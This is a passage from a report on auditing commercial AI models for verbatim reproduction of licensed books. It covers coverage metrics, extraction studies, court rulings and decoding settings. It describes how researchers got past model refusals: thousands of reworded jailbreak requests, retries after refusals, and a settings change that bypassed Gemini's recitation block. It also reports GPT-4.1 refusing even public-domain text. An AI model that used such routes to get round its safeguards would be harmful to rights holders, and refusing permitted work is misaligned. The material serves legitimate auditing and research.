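- Five words are too few. In an example he made up, a book and an answer share the phrase "two cups on the table", which any model might write. The software also marks every place in the book where a matching phrase occurs, even if the model wrote it only once. A book of 300 excerpts has 30,000 answers to search for such matches, about 100 times as much text as the book itself. In 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, the paper reported coverage of 20–51% although no answer reproduced more than 20 consecutive words of the excerpt it was asked to write.
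- The summaries may leak the wording, as in his example of Frodo and Sam going down to the marsh, which the five-word trimming would not catch. For GPT-4o, the released code also contains an instruction to use every sentence of the summary in order.
- The paper lacks the right control, which is the whole procedure run on books published after the models' training. Liu and colleagues did fine-tune models on synthetic stories and described the result as "near-zero extraction". Cooper points out that GPT-4o still covered 19.4% of *The Handmaid's Tale* in that test, up from 6.3% before fine-tuning, while its longest run stayed at 18 words. If 19.4% is near zero in a control, it cannot mean that the model has memorised a fifth of the book in the main experiment.

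He also questions whether the output could replace a book, since the matches are scattered, out of order and recognisable only by comparison with the original. He estimates that generating the GPT-4o answers cost more than $11,000.

Liu and colleagues do not appear to have published a separate reply. The version of their paper dated 16 September 2026 does, however, give figures for the length of the matches, which Cooper had said were missing:

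| Length of the run that covers a word | Fine-tuned on Murakami, tested on other authors | Fine-tuned and tested on the same author |
|---|---|---|
| 5–9 words | 76.6% of covered words | 89.8% |
| 10–19 words | 11.7% | 6.7% |
| 20–49 words | 6.1% | 1.8% |
| 50 words or more | 5.6% | 1.7% |

These figures mostly support Cooper. Average coverage was 48.5% in the Murakami experiments and 35.2% in the same-author ones, so runs of at least 50 words covered only about 2.7% and 0.6% of a typical book. Some books were exceptions, though. Fine-tuned GPT-4o reproduced 68.9% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* in runs of at least 50 words, and 43.6% of both *The Hunger Games* and *Twilight*. For these three books, the claim of extensive memorisation holds even without the short matches.

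The same version includes the comparison with unrelated books that gave average coverage of 11.1%. Liu and colleagues treat this as the chance level. It is well below their main results but higher than the 7.36% that ordinary GPT-4o scored on the books it was asked about, which fits Cooper's suggestion that fine-tuning on novels makes a model's prose more like a novel's in general. The comparison cannot measure leakage, because its summaries describe a different book from the one the researchers matched against.

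Liu and colleagues tested leakage separately, by checking whether summaries that shared more with the original led to longer copied runs. They found almost no relationship across 73,170 pairs of excerpt and model. This is good evidence that the summaries did not cause the long runs, but weaker evidence about the five-word matches, because the test used only the longest run from each excerpt. On average, a summary contained 57% of the names in the passage it described, so many short matches may well have come from the prompt. A test on books published after the models' training would settle the matter, but they have not reported one. They have softened the phrase "near-zero extraction", which Cooper criticised. In their September abstract they claim only that synthetic text yields much less extraction, but their abstract on the ICML 2026 conference website keeps the original phrase.

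The long runs are the useful evidence for a licensor. A single answer with 460 consecutive words from a book is more than twice the HarperCollins limit, and the argument about coverage doesn't affect this. Even if every match were genuine, the coverage figure could not show a breach of the 5% cap, because it pools 100 answers for each excerpt and the reported cap applies to one user session. The provider might also object that the tester had altered the model, so the licence would have to cover fine-tuned versions.

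### Paraphrase, translation and copied plots

A model can take a great deal from a book without repeating its words. The lighthouse sentence could become:

> Every night before he ate, the man who kept the light would wind his clock, and in a westerly storm he checked the number of ships a second time.

This version keeps every event in the original order, but it never matches the original for more than one word in a row, so block matching finds no passage long enough to count.

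Researchers can measure the overlap between two texts by counting the words they share in the same order, with gaps allowed, or by calculating the share of names or other distinctive words that carry over. They can also have a model turn each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then calculate how close the lists are. The CopyBench benchmark (Chen et al., 2024) covers both literal and non-literal reproduction.

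These measures can give very different results for the same text. For the summaries in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu and colleagues told GPT-4o to keep the characters' names and the order of the sentences, so each summary closely retells its excerpt. The score for shared words in order averaged only 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1. The summaries contained 20% of the excerpts' distinctive words and 57% of their names, and the similarity in meaning was 0.66. A tester would have found much more copying by measuring meaning than by measuring shared words.

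None of these scores can be converted into a number of consecutive words or a percentage of a book. A meaning score of 0.66 does not mean the model reproduced 66% of the text. A fair review or a study guide might score as high as a chapter rewritten line by line. The tester would need a cut-off score, and no published licence gives one.

Retold plots are also poor evidence about where the model got its material. Without fine-tuning, GPT-4o expanded the *Coraline* summary into a version with the old house, the retired actresses, their Highland terriers and the man upstairs with his mouse circus, but all of these details were in the prompt. Even when a prompt contains only the title, a model could have learned the plot from reviews and encyclopedia articles without storing any of the novel's text.

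Word matching cannot detect a translated copy, since a French version of the lighthouse sentence would share no words with the English one. A tester could have software translate it back, but the software would choose the wording, so a count of identical words would not measure what the model copied. Word matching does work if the model has memorised a published French edition, because the tester can compare the output with that edition. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 405B only on English text, and it then reproduced much of two French novels in French. A publisher that licenses editions in several languages should therefore test for copying of each edition's own text, using the same measures and limits as for the English original.

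## Prompting a deployed model to reproduce a protected text

After deciding how to measure copying, a tester has to get the model to produce text to measure. The methods range from asking a question that any reader might ask to training the model further. More effort tends to draw out more of the protected text, but it also makes the test less like ordinary use and the result easier for the provider to dispute. A tester should therefore start with the easiest methods and record which one produced each passage.

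### Questions and direct requests

Most people who ask a chatbot about a book want to know what happens in it or whether to read it, and a good answer rarely needs more than a phrase of the original. Ordinary questions are therefore a poor way to find memorised text, but they are still worth a few hours of an audit. If "What is chapter three about?" returned 300 words of the chapter, the provider could not object that the prompt was unusual. Requests to write in the manner of a book seem almost as unlikely to produce long verbatim passages. When Liu and colleagues asked ordinary GPT-4o to write passages from summaries, it never reproduced more than 26 words in a row.

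A direct request names a passage, such as the first page of a particular biography, without quoting the book, so the tester cannot have supplied any matching words in the output. A refusal does not show whether the model has memorised the passage. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, refused to continue novels that it could reproduce almost in full.

The system may also invent a passage. When Ahmed and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to continue *A Game of Thrones*, it wrote a scene in which Ser Waymar faces the Others in the snow while Will watches, with the right characters and roughly the right events. The researchers searched the novel for phrases from the scene and confirmed that GPT-4.1 had not copied it. Someone who had read the book years ago could easily mistake the scene for the original, so a tester has to compare every answer with the text. All four systems in the study produced thousands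 of words of this kind. Such passages cannot breach a cap on consecutive words, but a lawyer might want to see them if the licence forbids "substantially similar" output.

### Continuing from an opening line

Researchers usually test for memorisation by giving a model 50 tokens of a training text and checking whether it produces the next 50. This works well on a model that has had only its main training, because it continues whatever text it receives. Developers train chatbots further to hold a conversation, and a chatbot given half a sentence doesn't usually finish it.

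Ahmed and colleagues sent the system only the beginning of each book's opening lines, with an instruction to continue the text exactly as it appears in the original work. If the reply roughly matched the rest of those lines, they repeatedly asked the system to continue, in some runs hundreds of times. A run ended when the system refused, wrote a closing phrase such as "THE END" or returned an error, or when the request limit was reached. They then joined the replies in order and compared the result with the book.

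The researchers asked for the book in pieces because a model is less likely to copy a long passage word for word than a short one. When the system continued chapter five, it was working from its own version of chapters one to four. A publisher could run the same test with a short program and an ordinary API account.

The method has a serious weakness because it starts in only one place. Once a system drifts from the text, every later request to continue builds on text the system invented, and the run may never reach a later chapter that the model has memorised. In most of the study's runs, the system reproduced at least part of the first chapter and then diverged.

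GPT-4.1, by contrast, stopped because it refused to continue after the first chapter. Its last reply on *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* ended with the words "That is the end of Chapter One." The researchers then ran the procedure again from the first sentence of every chapter. They also retried after refusals, because GPT-4.1 sometimes refused a request and later accepted an identical one. This recovered more text than the single run, so the first result had understated how much GPT-4.1 had memorised.

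A publisher has the full text, so it can prompt the model with a passage from any page. It should test many points in each book and exclude the sentences it supplies from the count of reproduced text. More starting points make the test more expensive and weaken the claim that an ordinary user could get the same text, since a user without the book would not know how chapter nine begins.

### Altered wording and fine-tuning

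Some systems refuse a plain request but comply when the wording changes. Security researchers call a prompt that defeats a system's safeguards a jailbreak, and a simple way to find one is to try many altered versions of a request until one succeeds. A system that refuses almost every time can still fail this test, because the tester needs only one success. Ahmed and colleagues used the first published method they tried, which worked straight away, and did not test stronger ones. They allowed up to 10,000 attempts for each book.

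The researchers altered the wording only to get the first reply. After that, they went back to asking the system to continue, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet often did so for hundreds of requests. A provider's terms of use may forbid attempts to get round its safeguards, so a licensor that plans to test this way should get permission, preferably in the licence itself.

Fine-tuning takes the most effort. Liu and colleagues used it to obtain runs of more than 460 words, but such a result matters for an output limit mainly when the provider offers fine-tuning to customers and the licence covers the models they make with it.

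### What four commercial systems reproduced

Ahmed and colleagues tested four systems on thirteen books between mid-August and mid-September 2025. Eleven of the books were in copyright in the United States: the first and fourth *Harry Potter* novels, *1984*, *The Hobbit*, *The Catcher in the Rye*, *A Game of Thrones*, *Beloved*, *The Da Vinci Code*, *The Hunger Games*, *Catch-22* and *The Duchess War*. *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby* were in the public domain. The control was *The Society of Unknowable Objects*, a novel published on 31 July 2025, at least six months after the stated end of each model's training data. None of the systems could continue its opening.

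The first *Harry Potter* novel gave the most striking results. Near-verbatim recall measures the share of the book recovered, counting only long, ordered and almost exact passages.

| System | Altered requests before it complied | Share of the book recovered | Requests to continue | Cost of those requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 480 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None needed | 76.8% | 171 | $2.44 |
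| Grok 3 | None needed | 70.3% | 52 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 31 | $1.37 |

Even GPT-4.1's 4.0% amounts to about 3,200 words. The longest exact passage an earlier research team extracted from ChatGPT 3.5 was slightly over 4,000 characters, or perhaps 700 words.

Results for the other books varied widely. Claude reproduced more than 94% of *1984*, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*, and at least 32% of three other books. Most of the remaining runs recovered 10% or less. GPT-4.1 reproduced nothing from *A Game of Thrones* that was long enough to count. Grok 3 recovered only 1.3% of it, but the novel is so long that this came to about 3,700 words. Claude's run on *The Hobbit* cost $134.87, while some of GPT-4.1's runs cost 16 cents because it refused early.

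It is hard to tell from outside why a run stopped. Grok 3 reproduced *1984* until the 24th request to continue, then refused and offered to go on "in a way that respects the source material". Other Grok runs ended because the company's servers returned errors. GPT-4.1 eventually refused on every book, including *Frankenstein*, which was first published in 1818. A refusal is therefore weak evidence that a system has detected a protected text.

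Gemini 2.5 Pro complied with the requests less readily than the table suggests. In early trials it sometimes returned an empty reply with a link to Google's documentation about the recitation of copyrighted material. The researchers got past this by changing a setting and adding a few words to the request. They do not call this a jailbreak, though Google might consider it one. Only Grok 3 wrote out most of the novel without the researchers trying to get round a safeguard.

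These figures show how much text each system could reproduce, and they are poor estimates of how much it usually reproduces. The researchers mostly report the single run that recovered the most text, and they tuned the settings separately for each system. They warn against using the results to rank the four systems.

Ahmed and colleagues told the four companies about the results on 9 September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. By 29 November, Anthropic had withdrawn Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its chat app. On 9 December the procedure still worked on some of the systems. All four companies have since released newer models. Larger models tend to memorise more, and providers may have strengthened their safeguards, so nobody can work out from the 2025 percentages what a current system will reproduce. A licensor has to test the version that its provider sells today. It should also hold back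 some prompts when it reports a problem, since the provider could block the reported prompts without removing the memorised text from the model.

### The results under a 200-word and 5% limit

The HarperCollins caps of 200 consecutive words and 5% of a book do not apply to any of these tests, because that licence covers older nonfiction titles and a model that nobody has officially named. They still provide a useful illustration of how such a limit would work on real output. Ahmed and colleagues give the length of the longest near-verbatim block, in words, for four of the books:

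| Book | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 6,658 | 821 | 9,070 | 6,337 |
| *Frankenstein* | 8,732 | 474 | 448 | 275 |
| *The Hobbit* | 8,835 | 205 | 571 | 1,816 |
| *A Game of Thrones* | 1,091 | 0 | 138 | 836 |

The longest block exceeds 200 words in fourteen of the sixteen runs. GPT-4.1's run on *Harry Potter* is the clearest case of meeting one cap while exceeding the other. It reproduced 4.0% of the book, within the 5% cap, but its longest block is about four times the 200-word cap. Grok 3 similarly reproduced 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones*, with a block of 836 words. Five per cent of that novel is about 14,000 words, so the percentage cap offers little protection to long books.

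Near-verbatim blocks can contain small errors, which could change this reading if only exact runs count. GPT-4.1's 821 words would need at least four errors, well spread out, to contain no exact run of more than 200 words. Gemini's 9,070 words would need at least 45. One error in the right place would be enough for GPT-4.1's 205 words from *The Hobbit*.

It is also unclear whether the 200-word cap applies to each reply or to the whole conversation. After the opening exchange, the researchers capped each of Claude's replies at 250 tokens, or roughly 190 words, so its block of 6,658 words must run across about 35 replies. If the 200-word cap applies to each reply, Claude could write out nearly the whole novel without any of those replies exceeding it. If it applies to the conversation, Claude exceeded it many times over. The Australian Society of Authors describes the 5% cap as covering all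 the outputs in a session, and it would be odd for the 200-word cap to start again with every reply, but a licensor would be wise to specify this in the contract. A tester should measure the longest run both within single replies and across the whole conversation.

### Famous novels and backlist titles

Ahmed and colleagues wanted to know whether long passages could be extracted from commercial systems at all, so they took most of their books from titles that earlier research had found Llama 3.1 70B to have heavily memorised. That suited their purpose, but it means that their percentages describe some of the most copied novels in English. *The Duchess War*, a 2012 romance by Courtney Milan, is probably closer to an ordinary title. All four systems failed to continue its opening, even though it was in the same pirated collection as the other books.

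Publishers mostly license books that are even less famous, and a model is much less likely to memorise those, so a licensor cannot infer from the *Harry Potter* result that a model is reproducing its backlist.

A test in which the model reproduces no passages from a publisher's backlist does not show that the provider's safeguards work. If the model has not memorised a book, it would pass the test without any safeguards. The provider might then train its next model on more copies of the same book, or on a new bestseller by the same author, and the licensor would not know from the test whether the limit will hold.

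A better audit includes the licensor's most popular titles and a sample of the rest. It also needs a positive control, a text the model can almost certainly reproduce, such as the opening of *Frankenstein*. If the system reproduces *Frankenstein* but not a licensed title, the prompts work, so the failure on the licensed title is informative. If it reproduces neither, the prompts may be at fault or the system may refuse all such requests, as GPT-4.1 tended to. A public-domain control is limited, because a provider may filter licensed books but not old ones.

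Reviews, retailers' previews and fan sites are most likely to repeat the opening of a book, so a test of first pages alone will tend to find more copying than a test of the whole book. A licensor that wants to find one breach should begin with the opening, but one that wants to learn how much of the book is at risk should pick starting points at random, including some in the middle of chapters.

### Whether a forced answer counts as a breach

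If a tester obtains 821 words of a licensed book after 5,179 altered requests, the provider would probably say that the limit was not meant to prevent this. Publishers want output limits so that readers do not use a chatbot in place of the book, and no reader would go to such trouble for a first chapter. Extracting the complete *Harry Potter* from Claude cost more than $100, far more than a paperback. Ahmed and colleagues accept that their use was not typical, and repeat a remark from earlier work that "there are easier and more effective ways to pirate a book."

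The provider could add that perfect safeguards may be impossible. If one successful jailbreak is a breach, every provider that signs such a clause is in breach from the first day, and the parties are unlikely to have intended that. On this view, the provider promised to make reasonable efforts, and a safeguard that holds for 5,178 requests seems to meet that standard.

The licensor can reasonably reply that the altered requests contained almost none of the book, so the 821 words came from the model. Once someone finds a working prompt, they may share it with people who would never have found it themselves. The clause may also limit what the model is able to reproduce, as The Bookseller's wording of the HarperCollins limit suggests. A provider can also check answers as well as requests. If a system refuses most requests for a book but prints 821 words of it when one gets through, it had no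 effective check on its answers.

The licensor and the provider disagree about whether the provider promised that the system cannot exceed the limit or only that it will not do so in normal use. The licensor has the better case if the contract sets a fixed numerical limit and does not mention attacks, since the parties could have included an exception for them, while the provider has the better case if the contract mentions reasonable efforts or ordinary users. A contract that gives the licensor a right to test should specify which methods count.

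The argument does not affect text that a model produces in reply to a plain request. Grok 3 reproduced 70.3% of *Harry Potter* after the researchers asked it to continue the book word for word. Output limits are meant to deal with requests for the text, so a provider would have a weak objection if it said that ordinary users do not ask for a book in 52 instalments. Testers should therefore try plain requests before jailbreaks. A tester who starts with jailbreaks and finds a long passage will have to defend the method, even though a plain request might have produced the same text. For each passage found, the tester should report the type of request and the number of earlier attempts.

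### *Kadrey v. Meta*

Courts have considered prompted output in copyright cases, though apparently not yet in a dispute over an output limit. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, thirteen authors sued Meta for training its Llama models on pirated copies of their books. Judge Vince Chhabria's *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) sets out the evidence on copying. Meta had further trained its models not to output memorised text. Its expert then tested them with what Meta called "adversarial prompting", which the judge described as a method designed to make models regurgitate training data. The expert could not get more than 50 tokens of the plaintiffs' books from any model. The plaintiffs' expert got 50 tokens from the most susceptible Llama model in 60% of her tests, but testified that it could not reproduce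 "any significant percentage" of the books.

Chhabria concluded that Llama could not generate enough of the books "to matter", and he ruled for Meta on the training claim. His reasoning helps a licensor in one respect. He relied on adversarial tests to measure what the models could do, and the small amount of text they extracted was more persuasive because the prompts were designed to extract it. A company that cites a failed attack as evidence that its model is safe will find it harder to dismiss a successful one as irrelevant. But the case was about fair use, where harm to the market matters most, and a judge reading a contract might give more weight to how customers use the product.

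According to the U.S. Copyright Office's summary of *Kadrey v Meta Platforms Inc*, the judge noted that Llama "did not regurgitate any works", but the finding in the order concerns only the books of the thirteen authors who sued. Cooper and colleagues showed that Llama 3.1 70B can write out nearly all of the first *Harry Potter* novel, but J. K. Rowling was not one of the plaintiffs, and the researchers tested a version without the extra chat training. The difference between the two results shows how much depends on the choice of books.

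Fifty tokens is about 37 English words, although the order elsewhere gives the ceiling as 50 words. The usual research test also stops at exactly 50 tokens. An expert who limits a model's answers to that length cannot find a 200-word passage, so a licensor who receives such a result from a provider should ask how long the answers could be.

The authors also claim that Meta distributed their books to others while downloading them, and a hearing on that claim is set for 25 February 2027 (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, *Kadrey v. Meta gets scheduling order*, 2026). In July 2026 the judge refused to let the authors appeal early against the part of his ruling on the downloading itself. He expected a final judgment soon in at least one of the cases against Meta, which would let the appeal court consider the main questions together (order quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World, *Judge Chhabria denies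 Kadrey book authors’ motion to seek an interlocutory appeal*, 2026). Other AI companies already cite the ruling in *Kadrey v. Meta*, and in October 2026 the Copyright Alliance (2026), an organisation of creators, filed a brief in the New York litigation against OpenAI arguing that the defendants were wrong to rely on it.

### *GEMA v. OpenAI*

A German court reached a very different result on different evidence. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers, sued OpenAI over nine song lyrics, and the Munich regional court ruled in GEMA's favour on 11 November 2025. The case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* reports that the judges were convinced that GPT-4 and GPT-4o contained the lyrics in reproducible form, and held that this memorisation was itself a reproduction under copyright law. TechnoLlama's *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI*, which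 criticises parts of the reasoning, reports that the court also found infringement in the outputs, ordered OpenAI to disclose information and left the amount of damages for later.

Ahmed and colleagues cite the case as an example of extraction with simple prompts. It therefore helps a licensor whose plain requests have produced long passages. It helps much less when a passage appeared only after thousands of altered requests, because the text in the case came out easily and the judges did not need to decide what a jailbreak proves. Lyrics are also unusually easy to extract. Many websites carry the words of a popular song, and the whole text may be only a few hundred words long, so a model can memorise all of it much more easily than a monograph.

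The judgment is not final. OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, according to the Swiss law firm MME (2026), and the case is now before the Munich Higher Regional Court. The appeal was still pending at the end of July 2026, as the German music site laut.de reported in *KI-Urteil* (2026). The lower court saw no need to consult the European Court of Justice, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory, but Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* notes that a referral is still possible.

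The same regional court has since ruled largely for GEMA in a case over six songs against Suno, a company whose AI generates music. The judges heard some of the academic research on extracting training data and again held that a model copies a work if someone can get the work back out of it (The Freelance, *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright*, 2026). That ruling is not final either.

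## How decoding settings change what a test sees

Decoding settings are the rules that turn a model's token probabilities into text. One setting caps the length of an answer, and others control how random the choice of each token is. A model may copy a passage exactly under some settings, but under others it may change a word early on and then diverge from the text. A tester therefore has to know which settings produced an answer, and commercial systems do not always disclose them.

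### Choosing the next word

Suppose a model is continuing the invented lighthouse book after the words "The lighthouse keeper wound the". The book's next word is "clock". For simplicity, each word counts as one token, and the model gives "watch" a probability of 50%, "clock" 40%, "rope" 8% and "handle" 2%.

Plain sampling draws a word at random in those proportions. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable word. The other common settings change the proportions before the draw:

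- Temperature makes the choice more or less adventurous. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 100%. A temperature of 1 changes nothing, and as the temperature approaches 0 the result approaches greedy decoding.
- Top-k keeps only the k most probable words and rescales their probabilities.
- Top-p keeps the smallest group of words whose probabilities add up to at least p.

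| Setting | watch | clock | rope | handle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling (temperature 1) | 50% | 40% | 8% | 2% |
| Greedy decoding | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 60% | 38% | 1.5% | 0.1% |
| Temperature 2 | 40% | 36% | 16% | 8% |
| Top-k, k = 2 | 56% | 44% | 0% | 0% |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 51% | 41% | 8% | 0% |

In this example, greedy decoding never writes the book's word because another word is more likely. Raising or lowering the temperature makes the book's word slightly less likely, while top-k with k = 2 makes it more likely. If the book's word were "rope", which is not among the two most likely words, the same top-k setting would make an exact copy impossible, however often the tester tried.

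Beam search looks further ahead by keeping several partial answers at once. With a beam of two, it keeps both "watch" and "clock" and gets the model's probabilities for the next word after each. Suppose the most likely next word is "each" in both cases, with a probability of 40% after "watch" and 90% after "clock". "Watch each" then has a probability of 0.5 × 0.4 = 20%, and "clock each" has 0.4 × 0.9 = 36%. Beam search therefore ranks the book's wording first, while greedy decoding would already have chosen "watch".

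### The probability of a whole passage

The extraction probability of a passage is the chance that one answer to a given prompt, under given decoding settings, contains it. If the answer has to begin with the passage, this is the product of the token probabilities, each calculated on the assumption that the model has written all the earlier tokens correctly:

P(passage) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × … × pₙ

Over the 267 or so tokens of a 200-word passage, tiny differences in the probability of each token have a huge effect:

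| Probability of each token | Chance of an exact 200-word copy |
|---|---|
| 0.999 | About 77% |
| 0.99 | About 7% |
| 0.95 | About one in a million |

A single unlikely token can also make an exact copy much less likely, even if the model has memorised the rest of the passage almost perfectly. If all 267 tokens in a passage have a probability of 0.999, the chance of an exact copy is 77%. If one of them instead has a probability of 0.02, perhaps because the model learned a different edition, the chance falls to 1.5%.

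These are the chances of copying one particular passage without error. They understate the risk of breaching a 200-word limit, because a run of more than 200 words can begin anywhere in a long answer. Suppose a model writes 1,000 words of a book, gets each token right with a probability of 0.99, and returns to the text after every mistake. It will make a mistake about every 75 words on average, but the answer still has about a 60% chance of containing an unbroken run of at least 201 words. Ahmed and colleagues recovered near-verbatim blocks of several thousand words from commercial models, which shows that these models do sometimes return to the text after a mistake.

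### What one deterministic answer misses

Researchers have usually tested for memorisation with greedy decoding, because it needs only one answer and gives the same one every time. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) showed how much memorisation this method can miss, working mainly with Pythia, a family of open-weight models with public training data.

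In one example, the largest Pythia model was given the first 50 tokens of a training text, and its greedy output was compared with the next 50. The first 36 tokens matched. The model ranked the correct 37th token second, so greedy decoding picked a different one and the output diverged from the original. Given the correct 37th token, the model would have ranked every remaining token first. With top-k sampling at k = 40, it had a 16.2% chance of reproducing all 50 tokens.

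Another example was an encyclopedia entry on the Japanese handball player Yoshihiro Nikawadori, who competed at the 1988 Olympics. With greedy decoding, the model gave the year as 1984 every time. Sampling had a 9.09% chance of producing the correct passage.

The researchers then tested 10,000 examples from the Enron emails, which are part of Pythia's training data. For the Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights, greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of the examples. Sampling could extract up to 9.04%, given enough attempts. For the 12-billion-weight model, the figures were 3.07% and 16.07%.

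Greedy decoding can rank two models in the wrong order. It extracted more from Pythia 1B than from the similar-sized GPT-Neo 1.3B, but sampling extracted more from GPT-Neo at every number of attempts the researchers compared. A licensor choosing between two providers based on one deterministic test could pick the one more prone to verbatim reproduction.

Greedy decoding can also overstate how often customers would see a passage reproduced. If every token in a 50-token passage is the model's first choice but has a probability of 60%, greedy decoding will write the passage every time, while plain sampling would do so about eight times in a trillion attempts. A greedy result therefore shows a breach only if customers can get greedy answers from the product, for example by setting the temperature to 0 through the API.

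No setting reveals the most text in every case. When Hayes and colleagues allowed a single attempt and counted passages with at least a 10% chance of appearing, top-k sampling with k = 2 extracted more than with k = 40 or k = 80. With more attempts, the larger values extracted more. At k = 40, about 9,000 of the 10,000 Enron passages had a probability of exactly zero, because at least one of their tokens was not among the model's 40 most likely choices. Finding no copying at k = 40 therefore doesn't show whether the model would produce those passages under plain sampling.

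A greedy test can also miss a copy when the model's answer differs slightly from the original. In the passage from *The Great Gatsby* that Cooper and colleagues tested on Llama 1 13B, the greedy answer was a slightly altered version with a probability of 14.8%, against 14.3% for the exact passage, so an exact comparison missed the copy by half a percentage point. The 35.8% chance of a near copy came from only three versions of the passage, and there were many others that the researchers had not yet counted.

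### Adding up the near copies

Counting every near-verbatim version of a passage is impractical. If a model has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more than a trillion ways to change one or two tokens in a 50-token passage. Most of them, such as replacing "the" with "jazz", have almost no chance of appearing. Cooper and colleagues therefore search for the likely ones, using a form of beam search they call decoding-constrained because it follows the same rules as the decoding setting under study, in this case top-k with k = 40.

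The inputs are the model, the 50 tokens that come before the passage, and the passage itself. The search then works as follows:

1. The model calculates the probabilities of the first token of the answer. The software keeps the 40 likeliest tokens and rescales their probabilities, exactly as top-k sampling would.
2. It keeps the 20 likeliest partial answers and extends each with its own 40 likeliest next tokens. This gives up to 800 longer partial answers, each with a probability equal to the product of its tokens' probabilities.
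3. It keeps the best 20 of these and repeats the process until the answers are 50 tokens long. At the last step it keeps all of them, up to 800.
4. It discards the answers that are more than five edits from the original and adds up the probabilities of the rest.

The total is a guaranteed lower bound on the chance of a near-verbatim copy. The software calculates the exact probability of each answer it finds, and these probabilities can be added because the answers are all different. Any near copies it misses could only increase the total. For the *Gatsby* passage, the bound was 71.6%, about five times the probability of the exact copy.

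The bound can be far below the true probability, and it is zero if the search discards every near copy along the way. This is less likely for well-memorised text, which stays close to the model's first choices. For a 50-token answer to have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being generated, its tokens need an average probability of about 0.87, and at most nine of them can differ from the model's first choice. A search that follows the likeliest answers will probably find it. The researchers also built a version of the search that drops a partial answer once it has too many differences to count as a near copy, which leaves more room for the others.

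Their test of OLMo 2 32B on 10,000 Wikipedia passages also included greedy decoding. For the probability-based methods, a passage counted as extractable if its chance was at least one in a thousand:

| Method | Exact copies only | Up to five edits |
|---|---|---|
| One greedy answer | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Probabilities under top-k, with beam search | 1.42% | 2.57% |

The best method found more than four times as many passages as the usual test. The extraction rate for Wikipedia passages written after the model's training stayed close to zero, so the extra passages are probably not false alarms. Some of the edits are trivial. For one passage from *The Great Gatsby*, Llama 2 70B had a 77.7% chance of writing a version that differed from the original only by a space after a dash. An exact comparison that counts spaces would have missed this copy.

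A licensor usually can't run this search on a commercial system, because it requires seeing the probabilities of the 40 most likely tokens at every step and making the model continue from each of the 20 partial answers. Ahmed and colleagues could do neither in their tests of four commercial systems. Someone with the weights, including the provider, could run the search on a licensed book, using about as much compute per passage as sampling 20 answers.

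### Settings that mattered on commercial systems

Ahmed and colleagues set the temperature to 0 for all four systems. In principle this makes the answers repeatable, but they warn that other parts of a commercial system can still vary.

The limit on reply length also mattered. The researchers set it between 250 and 2,000 tokens, depending on the system. When they compared limits of 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 tokens for Gemini 2.5 Pro on *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, 2,000 recovered the most text, so a tester should try several limits.

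Gemini also tended to repeat itself, so the researchers tried two settings that discourage repetition. A frequency penalty makes a token less likely each time it appears in the answer, and a presence penalty makes it less likely once it has appeared at all. A strong penalty could hinder copying, because every book reuses common words, but it can also stop a system from getting stuck repeating the same text. Across nine combinations of the two penalties, the amount of the novel that Gemini reproduced varied widely. The combination that worked best for *Harry Potter* was not the best for *The Great Gatsby*.

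The reported Gemini run on *Harry Potter* was the best of many. Its requests to continue cost $2.44, while all the researchers' Gemini runs on that book cost $171.26. An auditor who reports only the best run gives the provider an easy objection.

### What current APIs still allow

Providers have since removed many of these controls. In 2025, Anthropic told developers moving to its Claude 4.5 models that they could set temperature or top-p, but not both. For Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, customers of Amazon's cloud service must keep temperature at 1 and top-p at 0.99 or above, and cannot use top-k, according to AWS's *Claude Fable 5*. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists almost the same limits. Testers therefore cannot repeat the 2025 temperature-0 test on these models through Amazon.

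OpenAI warns that the settings a model accepts can differ, particularly for newer reasoning models, which work through a problem in hidden text before they answer. According to OpenAI's rules for GPT-5.4, as quoted on a GitHub page, customers can set temperature and top-p, and ask for token probabilities, only if they turn the model's reasoning off. GPT-6 Astra accepts no temperature setting while it is reasoning, according to LiteLLM's *gpt 6 astra*, though customers can still cap the length of its answers. The reseller EvoLink reports that customers cannot turn Astra's reasoning off, which would leave them no way to set its temperature.

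| Model | Temperature | Top-p | Top-k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, through Amazon | Fixed at 1 | 0.99 or above | Not available |
| GPT-5.4 | Only with reasoning off | Only with reasoning off | Not mentioned |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not while reasoning | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

A system can also appear to accept a setting but ignore it. OpenRouter passes customers' requests on to many providers' models, and its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* explains that Claude Sonnet 5 ignores temperature, top-p and top-k. The request succeeds without an error message. A tester who asked for temperature 0 through OpenRouter would get sampled answers and might report them as deterministic. To check for this, a tester can send the same open-ended request, such as "write a short poem", ten times at temperature 0. Ten very different poems would suggest that the setting had no effect.

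Fixed decoding settings have some advantages for a licensor. If every customer gets answers at temperature 1, a test at temperature 1 measures the risk that the licence is meant to control, and the provider cannot dismiss a verbatim match as the product of an unusual setting. But the tester cannot use greedy decoding as a quick first check and has to sample from the start.

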